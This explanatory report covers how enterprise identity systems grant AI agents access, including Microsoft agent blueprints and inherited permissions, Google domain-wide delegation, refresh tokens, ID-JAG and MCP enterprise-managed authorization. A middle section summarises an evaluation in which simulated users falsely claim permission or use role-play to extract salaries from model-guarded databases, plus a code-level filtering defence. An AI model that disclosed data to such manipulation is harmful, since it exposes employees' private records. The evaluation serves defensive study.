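Access packages limit how long a grant lasts. A package is a bundle of rights that a firm assembles once and can assign to many agents. It may contain group memberships, directory roles, and delegated and app-only permissions. The agent can request a package, or its owner or sponsor can request one on its behalf. The sponsor is the person accountable for decisions about the agent's access. After approval, the agent keeps the rights until someone revokes them or the assignment expires. As the expiry date approaches, Microsoft notifies the sponsor, who can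 approve a renewal or let the access lapse.

An expiry date helps when a firm sets up an agent for a three-month project and then forgets about it. It doesn't limit what the agent can do during those three months, and a package that contains a powerful role gives the agent all of that role's permissions. If a sponsor approves every renewal without checking, the temporary grant also becomes permanent.

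### Google's domain-wide delegation

Google Workspace administrators can use domain-wide delegation to let a program access employees' data without asking them. This combines features of Microsoft's two forms of administrator approval. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* describes two uses. In one, employees open an application and never see a consent screen, which is similar to Microsoft's delegated grant for all users. In the other, a service account (an account that belongs to a program) accesses data on behalf of a user who doesn't need to be present.

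The service account specifies which employee it is acting as. Each request is limited to what that employee is allowed to do, as with delegated access, but nobody has to sign in, as with app-only access. An agent in Microsoft's on-behalf-of exchange needs a token from Alice, but the service account does not. By acting as each of the 400 employees in turn, it could read every file that any of them can open.

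Only a super administrator, the most senior role in Google Workspace, can set this up. They enter the program's ID, list the scopes it may use and authorise it. The change can take up to 24 hours to come into effect. If the firm has turned on multi-party approval, a second super administrator also has to agree.

Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* explains that the scopes restrict the types of data a service account can access but not the users it can impersonate. For job C, the firm could authorise a scope for calendars and leave out mail and files, but it couldn't use the scopes to keep the agent out of the chief executive's calendar.

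Google therefore advises firms to avoid domain-wide delegation unless a critical business need requires it. It suggests using ordinary user consent instead, or a service account that works under its own identity. Job C could use such a service account if employees shared their calendars with it. Each of the 400 employees would have to do this themselves and could decline, but the room planning would then leave them out.

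For firms that do use domain-wide delegation, Google's other advice is mostly about who controls the service account. Anyone who can act as that account can act as any employee, within the authorised scopes. Google recommends keeping the account in a separate cloud project that few people can edit, and avoiding downloadable keys, which someone could copy. The super administrator approves the scopes once, and the developers who run the agent then decide whose data it opens.

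Sim, which makes software for building automated workflows, describes in its documentation a workflow that acts as one employee after another, opens the Google Docs that each can read, and copies the text into a single shared knowledge base. None of the employees signs in. Google applies each employee's access rights when the workflow reads the documents, but it doesn't apply them to the copies. Unless the knowledge base has equivalent controls, an employee could find documents there that they couldn't open in Google Docs.

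## Why do agents that run unattended or across people usually need an administrator?

Anthropic's Claude Tag puts the AI model Claude into shared channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, where people can give it work. The company's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for letting administrators, rather than users, control what an agent can access. The agent may act long after the person who asked has logged off. And when several people direct the same agent, no one person's permissions are always the right ones to use.

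The two reasons are independent. Job B sorts Alice's mail while she sleeps, but it touches nobody else's mailbox. If Alice asks an agent to find an hour when she and five colleagues are free, it has to read six calendars, but she is at her desk while it runs. Both reasons apply only to job C, which reads 400 calendars overnight. Microsoft combines them when it recommends app-only permissions for an agent that "runs autonomously across the tenant". A firm that treats them as one reason may give an agent like job B the broad access that only job C needs.

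### When nobody is there to answer a prompt

Alice's absence matters to job B only if the agent needs a permission she hasn't given. The agent could then wait until morning, do without it, or send a request to her phone.

A user can also be present and still not see a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent that runs inside ChatGPT can often use the user's own connections to other apps. In Slack, it generally relies on connections that belong to the agent or that its builder configured, because Slack can't pause the run while the user signs in. The agent's builder may therefore supply the missing permission instead of an administrator.

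Credentials also expire. South argues that short-lived access tokens tied to a user's session are "fundamentally incompatible" with tasks that last for days or weeks, which is true if the agent has only an access token. Workday's *Setup Considerations* lists a four-hour lifetime for access tokens used by an outside company's agent, so one issued at 11 p.m. would stop working at 3 a.m. A refresh token solves this, and Microsoft supports refresh tokens for agents that work in the background on a user's behalf.

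Alice's own consent can therefore keep job B running every night, so her absence alone is not a reason to involve an administrator. Microsoft requires an administrator's approval for its agent identities, but that rule also applies to job A, which runs while Alice watches.

A long-lived refresh token is worth stealing, and an agent usually can't tell how long its token will last. Zhu and Berg (2026), in *Delegated Refresh Tokens for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose stricter rules for agents that keep working on a user's behalf. Both work at Atlassian, a software company, and their proposal is an IETF draft. Its main rules are:

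- The authorisation server sets a final deadline when it issues the first refresh token, and no later token can extend it.
- Each refresh token works once. The server then replaces it with another that has the same scopes.
- The server checks at every refresh whether the agent should still have access, so a valid refresh token doesn't guarantee a new access token.
- The agent uses the token for one task and revokes it as soon as the task finishes, fails or is cancelled.

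In the draft's example, access tokens last an hour and the final deadline falls about eight hours after the work begins, which would be enough for one night of job B. If each night were a separate task, the agent would have to start from a token Alice had obtained by signing in that day, so the job would stop while she was on holiday. A deadline several months away would avoid this, but a thief could then use a stolen token for longer.

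A refresh token still depends on an initial sign-in, which was a problem for one of Microsoft's own agent projects. In the original design, a person signed in and the agent exchanged that person's token for one of its own. The developers dropped this design partly because a script couldn't start the agent on an unattended machine. Instead, they gave the agent its own user account, which needed a single grant from an administrator during setup.

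### When the task outlasts the user's job

South describes an agent that onboards a new employee over days or weeks. It arranges hardware from the IT department, creates a record in the personnel system and enrols the employee in benefits programmes. Suppose Priya, a personnel manager, starts the agent on Monday and moves to another department on Thursday. If the agent works with her delegated rights, it loses access to the personnel system when she does, and the new employee may have a laptop but no health insurance. A refresh token doesn't help, because it only prolongs Priya's authority, and she no longer has any over that system.

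Once Alice leaves the firm, nobody needs an agent to sort her mail, so that job should stop. The onboarding, however, is the firm's task, and Priya was only the person who started it.

South concludes that the onboarding agent needs a lasting identity, separate from that of whoever set the task. If a step exceeds the agent's authority, such as a signing bonus above the policy limit, the agent should be able to ask the right decision-maker without halting everything else. An administrator will usually have to give that identity access to three departments' systems first, since Priya is unlikely to have all the necessary rights even before she moves.

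An agent with its own identity is also a more valuable target. An attacker who took over the onboarding agent could use it in all three systems for weeks. South therefore wants firms to be able to remove a compromised agent's identity from every system at once, because cancelling one token would leave the rest of its access in place.

### When the data belongs to several people

Under the overlap rule, Alice can't let an agent open her colleague Ben's mailbox, day or night, if she can't open it herself.

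Whether an agent needs an administrator depends more on who can already open the data than on how many people the data belongs to. Many firms let staff see one another's calendars. If Alice can see her five colleagues' calendars, her consent is enough for an agent that looks for a free hour, because it reads only what she is already allowed to see. An assistant who manages four directors' diaries could authorise an agent for all four. An office manager with access to all 400 calendars could authorise job C alone, using a refresh token for the night work, but the room planning would stop when that person left.

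If nobody has such broad access, job C could in principle ask all 400 staff for consent and store a refresh token for each person who agrees. If 5% refuse or never answer, the agent can read only 380 of the 400 calendars.

How much the 20 missing calendars matter depends on the agent's task. If it only counts how many rooms the firm needs, 380 calendars may do nearly as well as 400. A meeting appears in every attendee's calendar, so the agent misses it only if all the attendees are among the 20. If those 20 people are scattered at random, the chance is about 0.05², or one in 400, for a meeting of two people and negligible for a meeting of six.

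The result is much worse if the agent also moves meetings to free up rooms, because it must then check that everyone is available at the new time. The chance that it can see all the calendars for a meeting of *n* people is about 0.95ⁿ, which is 74% for six people and 60% for ten.

Refusals are also unlikely to be random. If all eight people in the legal department refuse, the agent sees none of their internal meetings and plans as though they had none. Other jobs require complete data. A payroll agent that lacked 20 people's records would leave them unpaid, and an agent that checks expense claims for fraud couldn't check the employees with the most reason to refuse.

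Collecting consents is also ongoing work. Every new employee needs a prompt, and each of the 400 refresh tokens can fail separately. An administrator could spare staff the prompts by approving the calendar scope for everyone, but this is still delegated access. In Microsoft's system, the agent therefore can't access the calendars of employees who never sign in to it. To include everyone, the administrator has to grant app-only access or, in Google Workspace, set up domain-wide delegation.

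Such a grant also covers the 20 employees who have not consented. Some may have overlooked the request, but others may have refused, and the agent will read their calendars anyway. If nobody can already open all the calendars, job C needs an administrator only because the firm has decided the plan must cover everyone, including people who object.

### The least authority that is enough

An agent that runs unattended or uses several people's data does not always need an administrator. An absent user's earlier consent may be enough, and one person may already have the rights to everything the agent needs. The table lists the least authority that would work in each case under OAuth, before any vendor adds its own rules.

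| | One person's data | Several people's data |
|---|---|---|
| User present | That user's consent (job A) | The user's consent, if he or she can already open all the data; otherwise consent from each person concerned, or an administrator's grant |
| User absent | That user's earlier consent, with a refresh token (job B) | Earlier consent, with refresh tokens, from one person who can open all the data or from each person concerned; an administrator's app-only grant if nobody has that access and the job can't leave anyone out (job C) |

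For user consent to be enough, the task must also be able to stop when that user leaves. Priya's onboarding agent would need an administrator even if she had access to all three departments' systems, because onboarding has to continue after she leaves.

Products tend to use simpler rules. Claude Tag roughly follows the columns of the table. In direct messages, Claude works through the user's own account and connections. In shared channels, it uses service accounts that an administrator set up, even if the person who made the request is still there.

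### Workday's two modes

Workday follows the rows instead, with its delegate mode for agents that respond to a user and its ambient mode for those that start because of a schedule or an event. Workday's *Agent Security* compares the two:

| | Delegate mode | Ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Requesting a day off for the user who asks | Combining data on a schedule |
| Identity used | The user's and the agent's together | The agent's alone |
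| Rights checked | The overlap of the user's permissions and the agent's skills | The agent's own permissions |
| What administrators configure | Which groups of users may use each skill | Which data and business processes the agent may access |
| What the log records | The agent as the one that acted, and the user it acted for | The agent only |

A skill is a type of task that an administrator has enabled for the agent. Workday's example is a recruiting agent that can create job requisitions, which are internal requests to fill a post. An administrator makes this skill available to a group called Recruiters. When someone asks the agent for a requisition, Workday takes these steps:

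1. It checks whether the person belongs to Recruiters. If not, it refuses the request, even if that person has permission to create requisitions without the agent.
2. It checks whether the person has permission to see the data and carry out the process, down to individual fields.
3. If both checks succeed, the agent can create the requisition. The log lists the agent under "By User" and the recruiter under "On Behalf Of User".

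Delegate mode adds a condition to the overlap rule, so Alice's right to do something herself doesn't automatically let her have an agent do it. Even in this mode, an administrator has to enable the skill and choose the groups.

When an administrator activates an ambient skill, Workday creates a security group for the agent. The administrator then has to assign that group to the policies for each kind of data or process the agent needs. The agent can read everyone's pay if those policies let the group do so.

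Each mode has its own account and credentials. An agent that helps recruiters during the day and compiles hiring figures at night needs both accounts, which keeps the two kinds of work separate in the log.

Workday's division is easy to administer, but it can give an agent more access than the task requires. Suppose Alice wants an agent to check her remaining leave on the first of every month. Only her data is involved, so in principle her earlier consent would be enough, as in job B. But a schedule starts the task, so under Workday's description it runs in ambient mode, where the system checks only the agent's permissions. The agent may therefore need access to a category of data that also includes her colleagues' leave.

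### Agents with their own user accounts

An agent with one of the user accounts that Microsoft offers for agents also doesn't depend on any one employee. Nobody has to sign in, and the agent can keep working when someone leaves. The account's token identifies the agent as a user, so it can also reach services that accept only users.

An administrator still has to make two grants:

1. The agent's blueprint can't create user accounts by default. Microsoft requires an administrator to give it that permission, which the administrator can later revoke. By contrast, every blueprint can automatically create up to 250 ordinary agent identities.
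2. Once the account exists, the agent needs permission to act on its behalf, with named scopes. In Microsoft's example, the scope is Mail.Read, which lets the agent read the account's mail.

An agent needs permission to read its own mailbox because Microsoft treats the agent's account as a user and the agent as a program. The program needs a delegated grant for that user, just as it would for Alice, and the grant is recorded in the same form as her consent. But the account can't sign in at a consent prompt, so an administrator has to authorise the agent instead.

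The account typically has permissions similar to a guest's, with more freedom to look up users and groups. It can gain further access by joining a group, including a dynamic group, which adds members automatically according to a rule. A rule that covers everyone in the sales department might also add an agent whose account lists that department, and the agent could then open the group's files.

A user account wouldn't solve job C's problem with refusals. If the account relied on employees to share their calendars with it, it still couldn't see the calendars of the 20 who refused or never answered.

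### When other people can read the answer

An agent may be permitted to read data and still reveal it to the wrong people. In South's example, a finance chief has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The chief can see salary data, but not every member of the channel can. Because the agent works with the chief's rights, it may post confidential salaries there. The consent is still valid, since the chief is entitled to see the data and to let the agent use it.

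Suppose the channel has three members:

- The finance chief may read {budget, forecast, salaries, board paper}.
- Alice may read {budget, forecast}.
- Ben may read {budget, travel policy}.

All three can see every post, so a post is safe only if all of them may read the documents it draws on:

*safe to post = what the agent can read ∩ what every reader may read*

With the chief's rights, the agent can read four documents but can safely use only the budget in a post. If a contractor who may read only the travel policy joins the channel, nothing is safe to post. The rule is strict enough that a firm willing to publish its total salary bill, but not individual salaries, would have to make an exception.

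An agent that uses only the rights of the person asking can still reveal data to others. Alation's *Security and permissions* describes a Slack assistant that works this way. Each user connects with their own credentials, so the assistant can't show Alice data she isn't allowed to see. In public mode, however, other people in the channel can see the reply, so if Alice asks about the forecast, Ben can read the answer even if he isn't allowed to see that data himself.

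An administrator's consent doesn't enforce the limit either. If an administrator gives the agent app-only access to all five documents, the budget is still the only one that is safe to post, but the agent can now leak four documents instead of three. The grant determines what the agent may read but doesn't affect who reads its posts.

Claude Tag has this problem too. According to Tenable, a security company, everyone in a channel shares one set of access configured by an administrator. Inviting someone to the channel doesn't change what Claude can access, but it lets that person talk to Claude there and see what it posts. By default, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can use Claude in channels, even without a Claude account, though Anthropic lets firms restrict this to members of the organisation or to certain roles. An administrator could keep a channel safe by giving the agent access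 only to what the channel's least privileged reader may see, but would have to check again whenever someone joined.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that authorisation must depend on the audience. South thinks finer-grained rules based on the attributes of each user and document could help, but expects complications in any implementation. In October 2025, South found no popular protocol that supported agents shared by a team.

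### Should the language model decide who sees what?

A firm could tell the agent who may see which data and rely on its language model to follow those rules. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in roughly this role. In one scenario, a model guards a salary database used by several simulated people. It should answer the personnel director but refuse an engineer, and unauthorised users may falsely claim permission or use role-play to get the data. A privacy score measures how well the model avoids unauthorised disclosure, and a utility score measures how well it helps authorised users.

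GPT-5.2 was the only model with a perfect privacy score of 100, but its utility score was 61, so people with a right to the data often didn't get a useful answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem, with 77 for privacy and 98 for utility. GLM-5.3 had the best balance, with 98 for privacy and 93 for utility. Newer models may do better, but even a privacy score of 98 is too low when a single leak can expose everyone's pay.

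Privacy also tended to get worse as conversations continued. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a firm that tested only the first answer would have thought it almost perfectly safe. Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorisation outside the model instead of relying only on the instructions given to it.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, built a system along these lines. Ordinary code enforces the permissions, and the language model only writes the replies:

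1. Before the model runs, the code looks up what each user may see.
2. A separate run of the model writes each user's reply, using material filtered for that user.
3. The code searches each reply for restricted information and replaces any reply that contains some with a refusal.

Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models on Yang's access-control scenario. It preserved privacy under every attack and also improved utility. The final check looks for particular pieces of text, so it might miss a salary described indirectly, such as "about twice what you earn". The model can't reveal a salary it never received, so the filtering before the model runs is the more important protection.

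Separate replies work in direct messages, but everyone in a channel reads the same post. To use this method in a channel, the code would have to give the model only what every reader is allowed to see. In the finance chief's channel, before the contractor joins, that means only the budget.

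## What is pre-authorised consent, and who gave it?

Vendors use "pre-authorisation" for several arrangements in which someone other than the user makes the decision and the user sees no consent prompt. Depending on the arrangement, that person may be the developer of a finance system, an administrator who approved a template months ago, or the administrator of an identity provider whose decisions another company accepts. Users can also approve things in advance themselves, for example by signing a mandate that lets an agent spend up to a set amount.

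### When the owner of a resource trusts a client

In Microsoft's narrowest sense of the word, the owner of a resource application lists the clients it trusts. Suppose the firm wants an agent to look up invoices in the finance system it built:

1. The finance system's developers define a scope called "view invoices".
2. They add the agent's ID to the system's list of pre-authorised clients, along with that scope.
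3. Alice signs in to the agent, which requests "view invoices" from the authorisation server.
4. The server finds the agent and the scope on the list, and issues an access token without showing Alice a prompt.

Pre-authorised consent covers only the scopes on the list. If the agent also requests "approve invoices", it needs consent for that scope in the usual way. The access is still delegated, so the agent can see only the invoices that Alice can see.

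An owner can pre-authorise access only to its own resource. The finance system's developers can't pre-authorise the agent to read Alice's calendar, because that access goes through Microsoft Graph, which belongs to Microsoft.

The people who give this consent may not think of it as consent. Two developers who add a scope to the list to spare their colleagues a prompt have in effect decided for all 400 employees. If they add "approve invoices", the agent could get that scope without Alice or an administrator agreeing to it.

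Pre-authorisation is also common where users can't consent themselves. Microsoft expects most customer-facing applications in External ID, its sign-in service for people outside an organisation, to need it. Customers aren't part of the organisation, so they can't consent to the permissions an application requests. If a firm offers its customers a support agent through External ID, the firm decides on the agent's permissions and the customers see no consent prompt.

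### One approval for every agent made from a template

Since August, users have been unable to consent to Microsoft's agent identities themselves (the attempt fails with error AADSTS82014), so delegated access for these agents depends on an administrator's approval of their blueprint. Microsoft separates three things that are easy to confuse:

- **Declared permissions** are the ones the developer lists as necessary for the agents to work. An administrator sees this list when reviewing the blueprint.
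- **Granted permissions** are the ones an administrator has approved for the blueprint's principal, which is the record that represents the blueprint in the firm's tenant.
- **Inherited permissions** are granted permissions that pass from the blueprint to the agents. The developer chooses which resource applications, such as Microsoft Graph, can pass them on.

A declaration gives no access, and neither does marking a resource application as inheritable. An agent inherits a permission only if two conditions hold:

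1. The blueprint marks the resource application as inheritable for that kind of permission.
2. An administrator has granted the permission to the blueprint's principal, either from the declared list or through a separate request that names it.

For an agent that helps teams to plan their work, the result might be:

| Permission | Declared? | Resource inheritable? | Granted by an administrator? | Do agents inherit it? |
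|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit calendars, in Microsoft Graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| View invoices, in the finance system | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Book rooms, in the room system | No | Yes | Yes, through a separate request | Yes |
| Read customer records, in the sales system | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The agents can book rooms even though that permission was never on the declared list. An administrator who reviewed only the list would not have known that the agents would get it. The agents can't view invoices unless an administrator also grants that permission directly to each agent.

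A developer may want each installation of an agent to need a new decision about its permissions. In one of Microsoft's examples, a small team of administrators uses an agent for sensitive operations, and the developer declares the agent's powerful permissions but doesn't make them inheritable.

### How one approval reaches 50 agents and then 60

Suppose the firm creates 50 agents from the planning blueprint, one for each team of eight people. In March, an administrator grants the blueprint delegated permission to edit calendars. Microsoft's system then includes that permission in the tokens of all 50 agents.

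In June, the firm creates ten more agents from the same blueprint. They inherit the permission too, because Microsoft applies it to "all present and future" agents made from the blueprint in that organisation. One approval now covers 60 agents, including ten created after the administrator gave it. Without inheritance, an administrator would have had to grant the permission 60 times.

If the administrator had instead granted the app-only form of the permission, each of the 60 agents could edit all 400 employees' calendars. An attacker would need to take over only one agent to gain that access, and agents made from the same template may well share the same weaknesses.

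The number of agents can grow, and so can their permissions. In July, one team asks for its agent to be able to send mail. If the administrator grants the mail permission to the blueprint, all 60 agents may get it, because mail and calendars both belong to Microsoft Graph, which the blueprint already marks as inheritable. The administrator could avoid this by granting the permission directly to that team's agent. In its examples, Microsoft favours granting permissions for optional features to the blueprint, because the administrator then approves each feature only once.

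Developers can also affect how far an approval extends. According to Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, someone with the Agent ID Developer role can change the inheritable list for blueprints they own. In the table, an administrator has already granted the blueprint permission to view invoices, but the agents don't inherit it. If the developer later marks the finance system as inheritable, all 60 agents would apparently get the permission without a new approval.

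Microsoft advises developers to declare only the permissions an agent needs at first, and to mark resource applications it may need later as inheritable. This keeps the declared list short for the administrator who reviews it, but an administrator who wants to know how far a future approval would spread also has to check the inheritable list.

### Which permissions can agents inherit?

Microsoft's instructions give two settings for each resource application:

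- **All allowed:** agents inherit every permission the blueprint has for that application, including any that an administrator grants later.
- **None:** agents inherit nothing for that application.

The developer can choose different settings for delegated and app-only permissions. For example, the planning agents could inherit all the blueprint's delegated permissions for Microsoft Graph but none of its app-only ones. A blueprint can list up to 60 resource applications.

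Microsoft's technical reference for Graph includes a third setting for delegated permissions, "enumerated", which passes on only the scopes the developer lists. Semperis, a security company, uses it in a worked example with permission to read groups. This setting would have kept the mail permission from spreading to all 60 agents. Microsoft's instructions leave it out, so a firm should test it before relying on it.

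### Can administrators see what an agent has inherited?

Microsoft warned that, as of May 2026, inherited permissions were not listed on agent identities in its admin centre or through Microsoft Graph. They appeared only in an agent's access token. An administrator could have opened the record of one of the 60 planning agents and found no calendar permission, even while the agent was editing calendars.

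The problem may have shrunk since then, but there is no clear sign that Microsoft has solved it. Semperis found two properties for inherited permissions in the beta version of Graph that the standard version lacks, so an audit tool that uses the standard version could still miss inherited permissions. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the admin centre shows each agent's "granted permissions", but the guide doesn't mention inherited ones.

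For now, the safest approach is to check everywhere a permission could come from. Compass Security lists four places: the blueprint's declared permissions, its inheritable permissions, the blueprint's principal and the agent identity. A firm with 60 planning agents could also inspect a token from one of them, since the token contains both the inherited permissions and those an administrator granted directly.

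### Salesforce pre-authorises people

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, uses the word for users instead of permissions. For each connected application, an administrator chooses between two settings:

- **"All users may self-authorize":** anyone in the organisation can approve the application at a prompt.
- **"Admin approved users are pre-authorized":** only users whom an administrator has approved can use the application, and they don't see a prompt.

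The administrator approves people by linking the application to a profile or a permission set, which Salesforce uses to give a group of users the same rights. If the firm approves a sales agent for the 30 people in its sales department, they can use it without a prompt, and the other 370 employees can't use it. The setting therefore restricts access as well as removing the prompt, whereas adding an agent to Microsoft's list of pre-authorised clients only removes the prompt.

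An administrator can also pre-authorise people later without meaning to. Suppose the firm links the agent to a permission set it already uses for sales staff. Anyone who then joins the department and receives that set is pre-authorised for the agent, even if the administrator meant only to give them access to customer records.

### Access between services run by different companies

Alice's agent, the project tracker it needs and the identity provider her firm uses for sign-in may come from three different companies. Normally, the tracker would show Alice its own consent prompt, and the identity provider would have no record of her answer. If the firm used ten such services, its 400 employees could face 4,000 prompts in total.

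*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes a way to avoid these prompts. The method is called ID-JAG, or Cross App Access. It works when the agent's application and the tracker use the same identity provider for single sign-on, which lets Alice use one work login for many services. The method involves two exchanges.

In the first, the agent's application gets a signed statement from the identity provider:

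1. Alice signs in to the application through her firm's identity provider, and the application receives a token that confirms who she is.
2. The application sends this token back to the identity provider and requests a statement for the tracker, with scopes such as "read issues" and "edit issues".
3. The identity provider checks that it issued the token to this application, then applies the policy that the firm's administrator has set. It can remove some of the scopes or refuse the request.
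4. If the policy allows the access, the identity provider signs the statement.

In the second, the application exchanges the statement for an access token:

1. The application sends the statement to the tracker's authorisation server and proves its own identity there.
2. The server checks the statement, finds Alice's account and applies the tracker's own policy.
3. If everything is in order, the server issues an access token for the tracker.

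The statement is a small piece of signed data. Each part of it guards against a particular misuse:

| Part of the statement | In Alice's case | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Her firm's identity provider | Statements from a provider that the tracker doesn't trust |
| User | Alice | Access to someone else's account |
| Destination | The tracker's authorisation server | Use of the statement at another service |
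| Client | The agent's application | Use of the statement by another application |
| Scopes | Read issues, edit issues | More access than the firm's policy allows |
| Expiry time and unique number | Five minutes in the draft's example | Use of an old or copied statement |

Each destination needs its own statement. Ping Identity, which sells identity software, gives the example of an assistant that prepares a meeting briefing from sales data in Salesforce and support history in ServiceNow. With a statement for each service, the assistant can use both, and the user's original token doesn't have to work at either.

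The method is meant only for applications that can keep a credential secret. Parecki and colleagues say that other applications should send the user to an ordinary consent prompt. The statement also identifies the application, not necessarily the particular agent, so if one application runs three agents for Alice, the tracker might not be able to tell which of them changed an issue. The draft leaves room to identify a separate agent but doesn't define how.

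### What happens when the token expires?

Parecki and colleagues advise the destination not to issue a refresh token. When an access token expires, the application uses another statement to get a new token. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, a guide for Python developers, explains that this leaves the identity provider in control of how long a user keeps access. A refresh token from the tracker would give the tracker some of that control.

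Alice doesn't have to be present for any of this. Anthropic explains that when a user signs in, Claude gets a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to request new statements. An agent could therefore update issues in the tracker while Alice sleeps. The identity provider would apply the firm's policy to each new statement without showing Alice anything.

In the draft's example, a statement lasts five minutes, but the access token issued in exchange for it lasts 24 hours. If an administrator changes the policy just after the tracker issues such a token, the agent could keep its old access for almost a day.

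### The destination can still refuse

The identity provider's approval doesn't oblige the tracker to accept the agent. The tracker's authorisation server can refuse the statement or grant fewer scopes than it contains. When the statement lists scopes, the overlap rule gains another term:

*agent's reach = scopes the identity provider approved ∩ scopes the tracker allows ∩ what the user may access*

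Suppose the agent requests permission to read, edit and delete issues. The firm's policy allows reading and editing, but the tracker allows outside agents only to read. If Alice can open 12 of the firm's 40 projects, the agent can read the issues in those 12 but can't edit or delete them.

Atlassian, whose products can accept these statements, describes the identity provider's message as "this request is allowed to be considered". Atlassian still decides whether the user is valid, which scopes to allow and what token to issue. It also requires each statement to contain a verified identity claim so it can match the user to an Atlassian account.

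Anthropic tells operators of such services to keep a list of trusted identity providers for each customer. A service must reject a statement from any other provider, even if the signature is genuine. Otherwise, another customer's identity provider could sign a statement about "Alice" and give an agent access to her account.

However, an employee whom the firm's policy excludes might still be able to connect the service herself. Anthropic lets a firm leave ordinary browser sign-in on alongside the managed method, and if the managed method fails, Claude asks the user to sign in individually. This keeps people working when the identity provider has a fault, but Anthropic's description doesn't distinguish a fault from a deliberate refusal. A firm can keep excluded employees from connecting this way by requiring the service to connect only through the identity provider.

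### MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization

The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses ID-JAG to connect AI applications to MCP servers. It was announced as stable in June 2026. An administrator approves a server once, and it is already connected when employees first log in. Each employee's access depends on their groups and roles.

In Claude, an administrator sets up pre-authorised consent for each connector, Anthropic's term for a link to an outside service. The administrator confirms the connection to the identity provider and chooses which roles will get the connector and which scopes Claude can request. Someone also has to allow managed access in the outside service's own settings. Employees see none of these decisions, which are made in at least three systems.

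The first adopters included:

- **Identity provider:** Okta, which also employs one of the draft's three authors.
- **AI applications:** Claude and Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor.
- **MCP servers:** Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase.

Okta (2026) counted more than 25 early adopters of Cross App Access in late June, including Cursor, Docker and Zoom. Anthropic made the feature generally available on 24 August, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026). Anthropic's help page lists ten connectors, the original seven plus Datadog, Notion and Slack. The finance company Ramp uses the feature for 2,000 employees.

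Okta was the only identity provider that Claude supported at that point. In November, Okta announced that its own products for managing agents would work with other identity providers that support Cross App Access, including Ping, Descope and Oracle (クラウド Watch, *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表*, 2026). That doesn't mean Claude accepts statements from all of them.

Pre-authorisation can also open a service to people who could not have approved the connection themselves. Supabase (2026), a database provider, previously let only an organisation's owners connect Claude. An administrator can now approve the connection for everyone, though each employee is still limited to the projects and permissions they already have. The number of people whose data access an agent can use may therefore grow from two or three owners to a whole department.

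MCP's extension is stable, but it depends on an unfinished OAuth draft. The draft's latest known revision is from 21 May 2026 and expired on 22 November. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone posts a new version, so the expiry doesn't mean that the working group has abandoned the proposal. Companies have built products on ID-JAG, the method the draft describes, though its details could still change. WorkOS notes that even Visual Studio Code's release notes describe ID-JAG as an emerging standard that is not yet widely adopted.

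### Do users lose sight of what acts in their name?

A consent prompt at the tracker would have shown Alice that an agent was requesting access to her account there. With ID-JAG, she may not find out until the agent changes something.

McGuinness, who co-wrote the draft, accepts that this is a real drawback. Approval moves from the service's consent screen to the identity provider's policy, the application's registration or an administrator's decision. Each organisation then has to decide how much its users can see. If its controls are weak or opaque, users may lose visibility even when the protocol works as intended.

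Users lose some choices too. WorkOS points out that consent pages often let people pick the account, workspace and scopes. Without the page, the service has to work these out from the statement. If Alice belongs to a general workspace and a confidential one, she might have used the page to connect the agent only to the general one, but now the choice depends on rules she didn't write. Model Context Protocol describes the loss of choice as partly a benefit, because employees can no longer connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. That protects the firm's data, but it doesn't help Alice if she would have given the agent less access than her employer did.

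Supporters reply that prompts don't inform people well anyway. The Agentic AI Foundation warns of "consent fatigue", in which users who get too many requests approve them blindly. An employee who faces ten prompts on her first morning probably won't read the tenth very carefully.

This is a good argument for asking people less often, but it doesn't justify telling them less. A firm could approve the tracker for everyone and still give Alice a page that lists each agent, the services it can reach for her and who approved the access, without making her click anything. The two exchanges allow this but don't require it, so whether she gets such a page depends on the firm or its software supplier.

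### Does power gather at the identity provider?

The other objection is that ID-JAG makes the identity provider too powerful. One policy there can let an agent into ten services on behalf of 400 people. A mistake in that policy, or an attacker who controls the identity provider, could affect all of them at once.

McGuinness replies that the identity provider already has this power. The tracker trusts it to identify Alice, so a dishonest identity provider could sign in as her without her knowledge, go through the tracker's consent page and give the agent the same access. On this view, ID-JAG makes this existing trust explicit and easier for a firm to review than a series of hidden browser steps.

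The reply is a good answer to the claim that ID-JAG gives a malicious identity provider an entirely new ability, but it is weaker against the more ordinary risk of a mistake. An administrator who puts the wrong group in a routine policy setting could, within a minute, give an agent access to the tracker on behalf of 400 people. Without ID-JAG, the administrator would have had to fake 400 consents, which would be an attack and wouldn't happen by accident.

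The reply is also weaker where a service has its own checks. If the tracker requires Alice to confirm new connections on her phone, and the identity provider doesn't control that step, the provider can't complete the consent page alone. The new arrangement is easier to review, but only administrators can review it, so this doesn't help Alice unless they show her the result.

Administrators may not see everything either. McGuinness argues that the relevant identity provider is whichever one the destination trusts directly, which need not be the employer's. Suppose Alice uses her work login to enter a software company's platform, and the platform then acts as the identity provider for its own services. The platform, not her firm, would sign the statements for those services. Her firm's identity provider would have a record of her login to the platform but might have none of what an agent reached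 from there. That would give the supplier more power and leave the firm's administrator in much the same position as Alice.

Anthropic also lets employees bypass the identity provider by adding personal connectors alongside the ones their firm manages, so the administrator's list may not cover every service Claude can use for them. Rebholz, in *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth*, recommends that firms turn the feature on as soon as they can, but warns that it fixes only part of the problem and can make them think they have solved all of it.

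### Finding the person who decided

When an agent has access that Alice doesn't remember approving, somebody else's decision explains it. Where to look depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who decided | Where to find the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner's list | The owner or developers of the resource application | The application's list of pre-authorised clients |
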